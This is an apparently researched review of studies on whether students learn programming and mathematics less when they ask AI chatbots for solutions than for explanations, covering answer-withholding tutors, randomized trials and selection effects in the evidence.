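*Help or Hype?* (Tsang, Wood and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that gave students more time. The 49 students were taking an advanced undergraduate course on embedded systems, the small computers inside devices such as washing machines and cars. Five times during the course, pairs of students spent 90 minutes studying a new topic, using a list of learning objectives. Each student then took a 20-minute test without AI but with the notes from the session.

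In the first four rounds, students used chatbots for half of the topics and had to prepare without them for the other half. Tsang and colleagues found no significant difference in scores in any of these rounds. In the fifth round, they randomly decided which pairs could use a chatbot and offered extra credit for good scores. Students who had prepared with AI averaged 78.2% and those who had prepared without it averaged 74.4%, but this difference could also easily be due to chance.

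That last difference is about 0.27 standard deviations, close to the gain that Contractor and Reyes found in their essay experiment. But the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 12. Partners could communicate silently and use their notes during the test, so the scores reflect more than what each student had learned.

The chat logs help explain why AI made so little difference. There was no program for the chatbots to write, and course staff had encouraged students to use them for a first overview of a topic. In an average log, students had copied 41% of their messages directly from the course's instructions and reworded another 33%. One message, "Know build and flash process for microcontrollers", was simply a learning objective. Only 18% of messages were original questions, and 5% followed up on an earlier reply.

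Most of these messages were requests for explanations, but the effort behind many of them was closer to that of pasting in an exercise and asking for the solution, because the student hadn't worked out what she needed to know. Students may have thought harder while taking notes or talking to their partners, which the logs didn't record. They also copied more in later rounds, when they were presumably more used to the task.

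The students still liked the chatbots, rating their usefulness for preparation 3.7 out of 5 after the first use and almost 4 after the second. Only 6% described checking what the chatbot told them.

*ChatGPT enhanced self-regulated learning in programming education* (2025) reports a similar mismatch. Combining ChatGPT with support for planning and monitoring one's own study improved motivation, engagement and confidence, but made no significant difference to programming knowledge (p = 0.79). Neither study compared explanation requests with solution requests. Together with the human-tutor experiment, the two studies suggest that chatbot explanations have no large, reliable advantage over other ways of studying the same material.

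### Feedback on the student's own work

There are good theoretical reasons to expect students to learn more from asking for feedback than from asking for solutions. A student has to write a program before she can ask for comments on it, so she does the work that asking for a solution would let her skip. She can also compare the comments with her own code.

Suppose her even-number program works, but it copies the even numbers into a second list before adding them up. If the chatbot replies, "Do you need the second list?", she has to think about what the list is for and change the program herself. If it sends back a shorter program, she can paste that in and learn much less. She may get the shorter program even if she only asks for feedback. In the Japanese Python course, students who only asked whether their code was right usually got a complete solution.

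There is very little evidence on whether asking for explanations or feedback helps students learn. The best-known study that might provide some is *AI in the classroom* (Guner and Er, 2025). Other researchers have cited it as showing that students benefit most from AI when they use it to refine code rather than generate all of it. Students completed programming tasks in three sessions and could use ChatGPT in each. They had no guidance in the first session, hands-on training in writing prompts in the second, and a guide with sample prompts in the third. After each session, they took a test on its topic.

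Guner and Er sorted students into five profiles by the prompts they wrote, ranging from "AI-Reliant Code Generators" through "AI-Assisted Code Refiners" to "AI-Independent Coders". Test scores differed between the profiles, and the mix of profiles changed from one session to the next. Training in prompting significantly affected how students used ChatGPT, so these habits can change.

The design can't show that refining code caused better scores, though. The study grouped students into profiles by their own behaviour, and a student can refine her code only if she can write some. Refiners would probably outscore generators even if ChatGPT taught neither group anything. Comparing sessions can't show causation either, because all students took them in the same order and each session covered a different topic.

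"Refinement" is also broader than feedback, since a student can refine a program by asking for comments, having an error fixed or telling ChatGPT to rewrite it more neatly. One of Guner and Er's profiles combines generating code with refining it, so refinement doesn't always start from the student's own attempt.

A 2024 study by Ma and colleagues has similar limits. *Teaching with AI* (2025), a systematic review, reports that they identified four patterns among students using ChatGPT: conceptual learners, code verifiers, practical coders and AI-reliant coders. The AI-reliant coders had higher assignment scores but lower final grades. Verifying code is fairly close to asking for feedback, but the grade results are for the AI-reliant coders, who may have been weaker programmers from the start.

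Other studies do not separate feedback from other kinds of help. The surveys at Maribor and Tartu had no specific question about feedback on students' own attempts. Shen and Tamkin counted requests to check code as debugging. The two people who did best in their experiment were asking about the assistant's code rather than their own.

Jin and colleagues have a category for students who shape the help they receive, which includes asking the chatbot to confirm their own ideas as well as asking for hints and examples. For students who made such a request and then used the reply passively, the estimate was 0.397 points higher per segment on the ten-point test, with a range from −0.288 to 1.083. That range is compatible with a small loss, no effect or a substantial benefit, and only some of the requests were for feedback.

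## Tutors built to withhold answers

A teacher who worries about students asking chatbots for solutions can give her class a chatbot that won't provide them. If asking for solutions reduces learning, such a tutor should help even students who only want the answer. It also allows better experiments, because researchers can randomly assign which chatbot a student uses but not why she uses it.

The clearest result so far is that withholding answers can prevent harm to learning. In a large trial in Turkey, students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse on a later test than those who practised without AI, but students whose AI tutor withheld answers did no worse. There is less evidence that students learn more with these tutors than through ordinary practice, and many students hardly use them.

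### How a tutor withholds an answer

Many of these tutors are ordinary language models with extra instructions. In *How Does LLM-powered Coding Assistance Shape Incidental Learning?*, Tran-Le, Thomas and colleagues (2026) print the full instructions for their tutor, LeetCoach. It helps students practise algorithm problems and runs on Gemma 3, a freely downloadable model from Google. Each time a student writes a message, the software sends it to the model with the problem, the student's recent messages and eight fixed rules.

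One of LeetCoach's rules forbids giving complete functions, classes or main logic, "even if requested". Others tell the model to ask questions, discuss why an approach might fail, and show syntax only in small examples unrelated to the problem. The last rule tells it to resist pressure. In a sample conversation, a student demands the complete function, and LeetCoach declines and offers to discuss how to calculate one of the totals the function needs.

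A language model doesn't always follow its instructions, however. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), one instructor rewrote a chatbot's prompt several times, but the chatbot "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions".

Designers can therefore add other safeguards. The table shows how four of them might work for the student whose even-number program prints 10 instead of 14, and how she could get around each one.

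| Safeguard | What the student sees | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | "What does the program need to remember as it goes through the list?" | Ask separately how to write a loop, test for an even number and add to a variable |
| Hints in stages | A general hint, then the number of the faulty line, then the corrected line | Click through to the last hint |
| A check on each reply | Nothing, if the reply contains code that solves the exercise | Ask for the solution in plain words |
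| A required attempt | A locked chat until she submits a program | Submit one meaningless line |

A student can also get around all four by opening an ordinary chatbot in another tab. Disabling copy and paste, as the German laboratory's software accidentally did, only slows this down.

Some of these tricks still leave the student useful work to do. If she asks for the pieces separately, as one student in Jin and colleagues' class did, she has to know which pieces she needs and how to combine them.

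Another approach is to give students the answer but make them reason about it. Tran-Le and colleagues describe two such techniques from earlier research. In "trace-and-predict", learners step through AI-generated code and predict the values of its variables. In "lead-and-reveal", the tool hides the code and asks learners to work out the algorithm before it shows each line. Both reportedly helped learners do similar tasks later.

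### The assistance dilemma

Withholding too much can also harm learning. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who built tutoring software at Carnegie Mellon University, used the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of deciding how much to tell a student and how much to leave her to work out (*Exploring the Assistance Dilemma in Experiments with Cognitive Tutors*, 2007).

Telling a student the answer saves time and keeps her from practising a mistake, but she may copy it without thinking. If she has to find it herself, she practises recalling and applying what she knows, but she may get stuck and give up. As with worked examples, the right balance depends on what she already knows. A student who has never seen a running total may not understand a tutor who asks what the program needs to remember.

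Koedinger and Aleven treated the balance between giving and withholding help as an open research problem. One practical response was to give hints in stages, so that a student could stop as soon as she had enough help. But some students clicked straight through to the last hint, which gave them the answer.

Older tutoring software estimated what each student knew and used that estimate to choose the next problem, while a chatbot usually has to guess what a student knows from what the student writes. Angel Chung, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School who built a newer tutor, described this difficulty in The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026): "Students usually don't know what they don't know."

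### An open chatbot and a guarded one

The most direct test of withholding answers comes from school mathematics. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 at a Turkish high school. They randomly assigned about 50 classes to practise with one of two chatbots or without AI. In each of four 90-minute sessions, students had a lesson, solved practice problems and then took a test on the same topic without AI.

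Both chatbots, GPT Base and GPT Tutor, used GPT-4. According to Tech & Learning, an education technology magazine, GPT Base worked much like ordinary ChatGPT and would give away answers, while GPT Tutor had instructions to help students find the answer themselves. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, reports that GPT Tutor included input from teachers and guided students with hints. Students without AI used traditional resources such as their textbook.

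Barshay reported in *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* that students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI but scored 17% worse on the test. These differences are relative, so if students without AI averaged 50 points on the test, students with GPT Base would average about 41.5.

Students with GPT Tutor solved 127% more practice problems than students with only a textbook, but their test scores were neither lower nor clearly higher. The scores don't support the conclusion of Live in the Future, a website that summarises the trial, that a tutor which refuses to give the answer "makes you better at finding it yourself". During practice, the hints probably helped students with steps they had to do alone on the test.

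This trial is better evidence about solution requests than the correlations at Maribor and Tartu, because students didn't choose their chatbot. But GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in more than its refusal to give answers. The researchers had considered that GPT Base could harm learning because students might use it as a crutch or because its mistakes might mislead them. Teachers' input could also have made GPT Tutor more accurate, so accuracy may explain some of the difference in learning.

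Chatbots now make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did in 2023, so the harm should be smaller today if those mistakes caused it. But if the harm came from students relying on ready answers, a chatbot that is nearly always right could make it worse.

### Trials with programming students

No programming trial has yet matched the Turkish design by randomly assigning students to an open chatbot, a guarded chatbot or no AI.

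Tran-Le and colleagues tested LeetCoach on only 19 students. Each student solved three problems on the same topic, with about ten minutes per problem. They could use the chat only on the middle problem, which the researchers made slightly harder than the other two. The nine students who had answered fewer than half of the questions about basic data structures and algorithms counted as novices, and the other ten as advanced.

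The researchers measured improvement as a share of what was possible. A student who went from passing 40% of a program's test cases to passing 70% gained 30 of a possible 60 percentage points, for a score of 0.5. On the problem with the tutor, novices gained only 0.06 on average, and advanced students lost 0.03. On the last problem, without the chat, novices did much better and almost caught up with the advanced students, who had passed more than 80% of test cases throughout. Both groups also needed fewer debugging attempts. None of these improvements was statistically significant.

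Tran-Le and colleagues suggest that thinking first took effort at the time but helped students later. As they acknowledge, practice explains the results just as well. Students had already worked on two similar problems before the last one, and the experiment had no group that practiced without the tutor.

LeetCoach also had a button that turned rough ideas or pseudocode (a program outlined in informal language) into working Python. The paper describes only the chat as limited to the middle problem, so students may have been able to use the button on the first and last problems too. If so, their results measured how well they could devise an algorithm much more than how well they could write it in Python.

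Chung's team at the University of Pennsylvania ran a much larger trial with nearly 800 high school students in Taiwan, who took a five-month online Python course after school. Every student had the same AI tutor, which was designed not to give away answers. For a randomly chosen half, an algorithm picked each practice problem based on how the student had answered earlier problems, how often they edited their code and how well their conversations with the tutor went. The other students worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

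Students with adapted problems scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam. The researchers equated this with six to nine months of extra schooling, a surprising figure for a five-month course. Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". According to The Hechinger Report, all the students had volunteered for the course, which could strengthen their university applications, and many were highly motivated or had programmed before.

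This trial suggests that choosing suitable problems matters even when the tutor's rules for answering stay the same. Adapted problems may also ease the assistance dilemma, because a student who gets problems she can almost solve needs less help to finish them. The trial did not test whether the tutor should have withheld answers, since all students used the same tutor.

Nie and colleagues tested an open GPT-4 chatbot in an online coding course with 5,831 students from 146 countries. They gave some of the students access and estimated that the chatbot improved exam performance for those who used it. But advertising the chatbot reduced the share of all students who took the exam, and students became less active in other parts of the course. The size of the drop varied by country.

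The two results are hard to combine. If offering a chatbot makes some students skip the exam, those who still take it may be stronger or more committed on average, so scores could rise even if nobody learned more. Still, the researchers offered GPT-4 without telling students to use it for finished answers, so the estimated gain for users is some evidence that an open chatbot doesn't always harm learning.

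### When students stop using the tutor

Older tutoring programs could raise achievement, but many students didn't want to use them. Students may also not want to use a tutor that withholds answers, especially when they can get answers elsewhere.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports one of the largest tests of such a tutor, a two-year trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Khanmigo is an AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, and for the trial it was set to coach students instead of giving them answers. Students in the treatment group used it with Khan Academy's practice exercises during their daily remedial mathematics sessions.

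The students moved up by 1.3 percentile ranks nationally each term, or 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year. Oreopoulos and Low estimated that a full year of active participation would add up to 0.14 standard deviations. But students rarely talked to Khanmigo, and largely stopped using it when it withheld answers. When they did write, they mostly typed bare answers or clicked on suggested prompts. The gains were similar to those from Khan Academy practice, so the exercises may account for most or all of them.

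A tutor can keep asking questions, but it can't make a student think about them. If she replies only "7", she has followed the tutor's rules but avoided the explanation the question was meant to prompt.

Students can ignore programming tutors in the same way. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10,235 code submissions from an introductory course that used two different AI tutors in different semesters, to see whether students acted on the tutor's feedback and applied it correctly. The tutors differed substantially in how students used their feedback, but ratings of how well the messages were written did not show this difference.

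One remedy is to build the tutor into work that students have to do anyway. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly varied two features of a mathematics practice program for more than 6,000 middle-school students. Some students got AI help, while others got only the program's usual support. Separately, some had to get three correct answers in a row on an exercise before moving on.

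The mastery rule, which required three correct answers in a row, led more students to reach that mark but didn't by itself improve their scores on a test a week later. Students who had both the rule and AI help had the most encouraging scores, but their gains were only marginally significant and came mainly from material in the first exercise they had practised. The combination makes sense because a student who needs three correct answers in a row has a reason to find out why she got one wrong.

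In autumn 2023, an experiment in a Harvard physics course compared an AI tutor, PS2 Pal, with an active-learning lesson in class. Students used the tutor on their own at home in place of the whole lesson. It took them through problems one step at a time, encouraged them to try first and didn't give a full solution in a single message. Fewer than 200 undergraduates took part, and they learned more with the tutor, according to The Hechinger Report. Because the experiment didn't compare the tutor with an open chatbot, it can't show how much the rule against full solutions contributed.

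### A tutor that 15% of students used

The University of Maryland tested its own tutor in autumn 2025, before deciding whether to offer it campus-wide. The trial covered 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in subjects from the sciences to the humanities. Liu, Sweet and colleagues report poor results in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*.

The tutor, the Virtual Study Assistant, used GPT-4o and looked up information in course materials the instructor chose. Instructors could set it to teach directly or to act as a tutor. The university recruited instructors who taught separate sections of the same course, according to its *AI Pilot Research Study*, then randomly chose whose students would have the assistant. Liu and colleagues also included some groups of similar but not identical courses.

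Among sections of the same course, students with access got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it. Across all courses the loss was 0.29, which was not significant at the 5% level. Homework scores didn't improve either. On the course website, the recorded participation of students with access in discussions, assignments and quizzes was 0.90 standard deviations lower. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

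Liu and colleagues also sorted students' requests. About 73.8% were for information, explanations or solutions, 11.3% were about practice or preparing for tests, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. The first category includes both "What does this term mean?" and "Solve question 4," so the figures don't show how many requests were for solutions.

The fall in grades also does not show that asking for answers harmed students. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that only 15% of students in the trial used the assistant. If the whole loss had come from those students, their grades would have had to fall by about one to two standard deviations, depending on whether the 15% includes students without access. That is far too large a drop to be believable for an optional study aid. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research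 Study* reports that the findings held even for students who had access but never used the assistant.

Something that affected whole classes must therefore explain much of the result. Instructors who had the assistant may have taught differently, for example by setting fewer online activities or by offering less help because they expected the assistant to provide it. Chance is another possibility, since the trial had only 30 instructors and a few strict graders in one group could have shifted the average. Students who used the assistant reported asking their instructors fewer questions than classmates who didn't, but this can't explain the losses among those classmates.

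The trial is also a poor test of withholding answers, because instructors could choose a mode that taught directly. Liu and colleagues tested whether adding an assistant to a course helped, and it apparently didn't. The university now tells instructors that access to such a tool "is not, by itself, an instructional intervention". *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in Chile, where guidance on using a course assistant raised exam scores but access alone did not.

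*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts the Maryland trial with a study of a different AI tutor in middle schools. That study found hints that a little mathematics practice with AI might help struggling students. The two studies differed in students' age, subject and tutor, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

### Tutors that instructors design themselves

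Li and colleagues got a much better result in a trial with 7,200 students at 19 universities. They encouraged instructors in statistics, data analysis and other applied subjects to design AI tools for their own classes, instead of giving everyone the same tutor. They randomly assigned classes to use these tools immediately or one term later, and compared exam scores with those from earlier terms. Students took the exams without AI, usually on paper and under supervision.

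Exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations more in the classes that used AI than in the classes still waiting for it, with a wide plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59. When the researchers gave each class equal weight, the estimated gain was 0.26. They found no clear change in how much students took part or how satisfied they were with the course.

Most of the instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. Students in 19 classes had coaching chatbots that asked them questions instead of only explaining. One student liked that the tool "gives hints along the way" and doesn't immediately answer homework questions.

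But the average class used AI for three teaching purposes, which could include exam practice, role-play or help finding course materials. Among students who commented on what they valued most, 49% mentioned practice and exam preparation. Li and colleagues say the trial was too small to tell which designs worked. The gain may have come from required attempts, unlimited practice questions or instructors putting more effort into a course they had just redesigned.

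They overstate the conflict between their result and earlier trials that found harm, including the one in Turkey, which two of them had worked on. In Turkey, scores fell with GPT Base, but GPT Tutor, which included teachers' input, did no apparent harm. The university study goes further because it found a gain on unaided exams, after a term of use instead of a few practice sessions.

Babaei-Balderlou and Shakya also reported higher exam scores in a smaller economics experiment. In *We designed an AI tutor that helps college students reason*, they describe a tutor they made by customising ChatGPT. The course had 140 students in four sections, and after the first exam they randomly assigned each section a way of studying (Fortune, 2026). Students took the exams in person without AI or notes. However, students who used the tutor also had discussions with classmates, which may have helped on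 their own. With only four sections, one unusually lively class could also have produced the difference.

### Letting students ask from the start

Some tutors make students work alone before they can ask anything. Fischer, Rau and Rilke tested this with 334 university students who had 25 minutes to study an economics text for a test. One group had only the text. Another could use an AI tutor the whole time, and a third got the same tutor after ten minutes of reading without it.

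*How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, a summary of the experiment, reports that students with the tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on average than students with only the text. Students who had the tutor from the start scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to wait. If the two tutor groups were about the same size, students with immediate access outscored the text-only group by roughly 0.33 standard deviations, and those with delayed access did so by roughly 0.13.

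Students with immediate access sent short, frequent messages as they read, while those who had to wait sent a burst as soon as the tutor became available. They may have saved up their questions and lost track of the passages that prompted them. They also had ten fewer minutes with the tutor, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reading alone first from the effect of having less help.

This result is a bigger problem for tutors that make students wait than for tutors that withhold solutions. Students were reading a text to prepare for a test, so the tutor had no exercise to complete for them, and most questions they could ask would have been closer to requests for explanation. Reading for ten minutes is also different from attempting a problem. A student who has only read about loops may not know what she has misunderstood, but if she has written `total = n` and seen the program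 print 10, she can ask about that specific mistake.

The tutor mainly helped students who knew little about economics beforehand and students who were less prone to procrastination and distraction. A beginner who gets stuck early has the most to lose from waiting for help. Students who manage their own studying well may not need a tutor to stop them from asking for too much.

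## Is the purpose the cause?

Even when researchers choose the chatbot, students decide what to ask it for, so in nearly every comparison between those who ask for answers and those who ask for explanations, the students chose their own group. Weaker students may ask for answers because they can't do the exercise, busy students because a deadline is close, and uninterested students because they only want the mark. All of them would probably do worse on an exam than their classmates even without chatbots.

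If that is the full explanation, a student's purpose predicts her exam score but doesn't affect it.

### A class in which purpose makes no difference

In a hypothetical programming class of 100, half the students are strong and score 80 on the exam, and the other half are weak and score 55. What they ask chatbots for doesn't affect their scores. Most of the strong students ask for explanations, and most of the weak ones ask for answers.

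| | Ask for explanations | Ask for answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong students (score 80) | 40 | 10 |
| Weak students (score 55) | 10 | 40 |
| Average score | 75 | 60 |

The explanation seekers average (40 × 80 + 10 × 55) / 50 = 75, and the answer seekers average (10 × 80 + 40 × 55) / 50 = 60. A researcher who surveyed this class would find a gap of 15 points and might advise everyone to ask for explanations. If every student did, nobody's score would change and the class average would stay at 67.5.

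The gap disappears if the researcher compares students only with others of equal strength. But she can't observe strength directly, so she has to use something like a pre-test. Suppose the pre-test puts 80% of the students in the correct half. The upper half then contains 34 explanation seekers, of whom 32 are strong, and 16 answer seekers, of whom only eight are. The explanation seekers average 78.5 and the answer seekers 67.5, a gap of 11 points. The gap in the lower half is the same, so the adjustment has removed only about a quarter of a difference that the purpose of asking didn't cause at all.

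Real pre-tests can easily be this rough. In the German laboratory experiments, for example, most people scored near the bottom of the first test. A programming test is also a poor measure of how busy or interested a student is. Following the same student from week to week doesn't fully solve the problem either, because she may ask for answers in the weeks when the material is hardest or she has the least time.

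Selection can also hide a real benefit. Suppose that asking for explanations adds 5 points to a student's score, but that strong students mostly ask for answers, perhaps to get through easy exercises faster. With the numbers in the table reversed, explanation seekers would average 65 and answer seekers 75, so explanations would look harmful even though they helped everyone who asked for them.

### Who asks for the whole solution

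The example of the imaginary class assumes that weaker students ask for more answers. *Examining the Usage of Generative AI Models in Student Learning Activities* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) looked at this directly by comparing 12 beginners with 12 more experienced programmers, all undergraduates at a Canadian university. The beginners had taken only introductory courses. The others, called intermediates in the study, were in their third or fourth year of a computing degree or had at least three years of coding experience.

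Everyone watched a ten-minute video about the "sliding window", a way to search a list for a stretch of items by moving the stretch's two ends instead of checking every possible stretch. They then had 30 minutes to solve a problem with it. Half of each group could use ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) but no other outside help. The other half could use documentation and websites such as Stack Overflow, but no AI. Chen and colleagues tested each program on 500 cases. They also asked students to explain in writing how they had solved the problem and how their solution related to the video, and graded each answer as strong, partial or weak.

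| Group (six students each) | Average test cases passed | Weak understanding of own solution | Weak understanding of the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners with ChatGPT | 410.7 | 4 | 3 |
| Beginners without ChatGPT | 80.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Intermediates with ChatGPT | 291.0 | 3 | 3 |
| Intermediates without ChatGPT | 290.8 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the six beginners with ChatGPT pasted in the whole task and asked for a complete solution, compared with two of the six intermediates. The other six students asked for code piece by piece. Chen and colleagues think the difference comes from when students first used chatbots. Most of the intermediates had learned to program before ChatGPT existed, so they knew how to manage without it, while many of the beginners had relied on it from early on.

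This fits the selection explanation, but groups of six students are too small to establish it. If experience made no difference, a split at least as uneven as four to two would occur more than half the time.

The students who asked for complete solutions passed an average of 495 test cases, and those who worked piece by piece passed 207. But the piece-by-piece students didn't understand more. Only one of the 12 students with ChatGPT showed a strong understanding. That student had asked for the complete solution, then requested detailed explanations and read them carefully. Two others who asked for the complete solution also asked ChatGPT to explain the concept, but couldn't follow its code.

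Chen and colleagues conclude that both relying heavily on ChatGPT and using it very little led to weaker learning. Their evidence about light use is a few individual cases. One student wrote, "I didn't want it to solve the entire problem for me," but hadn't understood the technique and never asked about it. Another used ChatGPT only for syntax.

However, the 12 students who didn't have ChatGPT understood the most, so low use can't be harmful in itself. The students who had ChatGPT but used it little weren't allowed to look anything up elsewhere, which left them with almost no help. They may also have been struggling from the start.

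Access to ChatGPT does seem to have reduced understanding. In the table, seven of the 12 students with access showed a weak understanding of their own solution, compared with one of the 12 without it. But part of that gap comes from how the researchers measured understanding. They asked students to explain their approach and graded answers like "Let ChatGPT write the solution" as weak, though such an answer is better evidence of who wrote the code than of whether the student could follow it.

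In *Does generative AI help in learning programming*, Lepp and Kaimre (2025) surveyed a larger group, 231 students in the Tartu Java course, and compared how often they used chatbots with their results. Petrova (2025), in *Frequent AI chatbot use associated with lower grades among computer science students*, reports that more frequent users tended to score lower on both programming tests, the final exam and the course overall. How helpful students found the chatbots was not significantly linked to their results.

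The survey related students' grades to how often they used chatbots, so it can't show that one purpose is worse than another. But the students most often used chatbots to find errors in their own code and to explain existing code, and less often to generate whole solutions. If asking for help with errors and explanations builds understanding, and the students were otherwise alike, frequent users in this class should have done better than the rest.

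They did differ in other ways. About a fifth of the class had never used a chatbot for the course, mainly because they wanted to learn and solve problems by themselves. That attitude probably helps on an exam whether or not a student has access to AI. Frequent users said they tried fewer ways of solving a problem and asked teaching assistants for help less often. The chatbots may have caused those habits, or students who already worked that way may have been more drawn to chatbots.

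The link between frequent use and low scores was strongest on the first of the two programming tests. This slightly favours selection, because we might expect the link to grow during the course if chatbots slowly held students back. But Lepp's later survey of the same course found the opposite for debugging, with a weaker link on the first test than on the second.

### Teaching pupils to ask differently

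Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing how students ask and checking whether their exam results change too. *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* reports an attempt to do this with 18 pupils, most of them almost complete beginners, in an elective computing class at a Dutch high school.

The pupils worked in an online notebook with a built-in chatbot called Juno. Researchers from Delft University of Technology had instructed Juno to guide pupils with questions and avoid giving solutions, but it apparently still gave them code they could paste in. For the first six weeks, nobody told the pupils how to use Juno. The researchers sorted the pupils' messages into executive requests, which sought a solution; instrumental requests, which sought understanding; and others. Almost a fifth of the class's messages were questions copied straight from the notebook.

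Pupils who used a larger share of their messages for executive requests got much lower grades on the midterm, which they took without Juno. The rank correlation was very strong, at −0.851, and even with only 18 pupils the true figure would plausibly lie between about −0.94 and −0.64. At Tartu, the correlations between purpose and results were all weaker than −0.2.

The correlation may be too strong for the requests to be its main cause. The pupils sent an average of about 25 messages each, and they also had lessons, a teacher and each other to learn from. The wording of those messages is unlikely to have decided most of the ranking on the midterm. Pupils who could not follow the course probably could neither write the code nor ask a good question about it, which affected both their grades and their messages.

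The researchers found signs of selection in their data. Pupils who sent more messages of any kind also got lower grades (−0.502), but this link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the pupils' self-reported programming experience. They didn't report the same adjustment for the share of executive requests, which matters most here.

That adjustment would also have been rough, because it relied on one self-rating on a five-point scale, and the average rating was 1.89. Two pupils who chose the lowest rating could still differ a lot in mathematics, motivation or how quickly they picked up the first lessons.

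After the midterm, the researchers taught the class the difference between executive and instrumental help-seeking. They held a class discussion, and then a researcher briefly went over each pupil's messages with them. The pupils had another six weeks with Juno before the final exam.

Among the 14 pupils whose messages the researchers could compare, the share of executive requests fell significantly after the teaching (p = 0.036). Before it, pupils commonly asked Juno to fix an error, pasted in the fix and moved on. Afterwards, they more often consulted Juno when their code was already working, probably to plan the next step or clear up a concept.

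Learning changed much less. The average grade rose from 7.28 on the midterm to 7.56 on the final exam, a rise of about 0.14 standard deviations that was not statistically significant (p = 0.083). If the earlier correlation were entirely caused by executive requests, a pupil whose share of them fell by one standard deviation would have gained roughly 1.7 grade points. Even a third of that fall should have raised grades by more than the 0.28 points the class gained.

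But comparing the two exams is a poor way to measure an effect on learning. They covered different stages of the course and may have differed in difficulty. A class might also improve or fall behind between a midterm and a final for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

The researchers describe two pupils in detail, whose grades moved in opposite directions. One, whom they call Mary, stopped pasting in errors and began asking how an algorithm works in general, and her grade rose from 7.30 to 8.65. Sam went from 58% executive requests to 64% instrumental ones, but Sam's grade fell from 5.50 to 4.37. The researchers suggest that better requests may not be enough if a pupil lacks the basics. A weak pupil who learns to ask what a loop does still has to understand the reply, connect it to the exercise and write the code.

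The researchers also studied a comparison class of 19 pupils at another school, who used Juno without guidance. There, executive requests were only weakly linked to final grades (−0.260), and the link was not statistically significant. If the type of request has a large effect on learning, that effect should have appeared in this class too, although these pupils used Juno less and less as the course went on.

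The comparison class also casts doubt on whether the teaching changed the pupils' behaviour. The researchers call the change "a direct result of the intervention", but the share of executive requests also drifted down in the class that received no teaching, though that share fluctuated a lot and there were few messages in the later weeks. The fall in the taught class came after a rise and looks sharper, so the teaching may well have helped. But without random assignment, the researchers can't separate the effect of the teaching from the novelty of the chatbot wearing off or a change in the material.

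### Three emails before an exam

The best attempt to solve the selection problem comes from econometrics, the statistical branch of economics. Gallegos ran two experiments in late 2025 in a compulsory third-year course at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile. He had built a course assistant inside ChatGPT from ten semesters of lecture notes, problem sets, exams and solutions. Every student could use it, so the experiments varied only the emails they received.

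In the first experiment, he randomly chose a third of the students to receive three emails before the midterm encouraging them to try the assistant. Use rose 11 percentage points from 51%, but scores rose only 0.05 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The analysis covered 303 students.

Before the final exam, he randomly divided the students again. About half received three emails on how to use the assistant, each with a prompt they could copy and paste. The first prompt told the assistant to act as a tutor by asking three diagnostic questions, guiding the student through a problem step by step without giving the final answer, and then setting and correcting a similar exercise. The second asked for five exam-style questions without solutions, which the student would answer one by one and the assistant would correct. The third told the assistant to present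 and solve an exercise, then check its own answer and list common student mistakes.

Students who received these emails scored 3.5 points higher out of 100 than those who didn't, from an average of 54.2. Gallegos reports this as a gain of 0.21 standard deviations (p = 0.03), with 289 students in the analysis. The share who passed the exam rose from 65% to about 77%. He could compare parts of the exam only for the business students, who gained about five points on open questions but almost nothing on multiple-choice ones.

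This is the closest thing to a causal test of the claim about purpose. Strong, weak, busy and bored students were equally likely to receive the emailed guidance, so the two groups should be roughly alike. Both groups could use the same assistant, and nearly all of the students (95% of those without the emails) used some AI tool to study. The outcome was an exam that counted, and most of them had to pass it to continue their degree. If the emails changed what students asked for and scores rose as a result, the rise can't be explained by differences between students who choose different kinds of help.

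It is hard to show that the emails worked by changing what students asked for. The assistant didn't record individual use, so Gallegos couldn't see the conversations. Instead, he asked students to rate from 0 to 5 how much they had used it as a tutor. The share who chose 4 or 5 rose by 10 percentage points, but this was significant only at the 10% level, and the average rating hardly changed. Students who had just received an email headed "Use it as a tutor" might also have been more inclined to say that they had.

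The ratings also look unreliable because 62% of the students who didn't receive the emails rated their use of the assistant as 4 or 5, although only 49% of them said they had used it at all. Some must have been rating something else, such as their use of ordinary ChatGPT.

Even if every rating was accurate, tutor-style use rose too little to account for the whole gain. If the emails had raised scores only through the extra 10% of students who began using the assistant as a tutor, each of those students would have had to gain more than 30 points out of 100. Three emails in the last two days before an exam can't plausibly do that. A good prompt may have helped students who already used the assistant as a tutor do so more effectively, but the emails probably worked in other ways too.

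One explanation is that students used the assistant more. The share who used it rose by 11 percentage points, as in the first experiment, and the average number of uses rose from about 2.9 to 4.0. The extra use alone probably didn't raise scores much, since a similar increase before the midterm had little visible effect.

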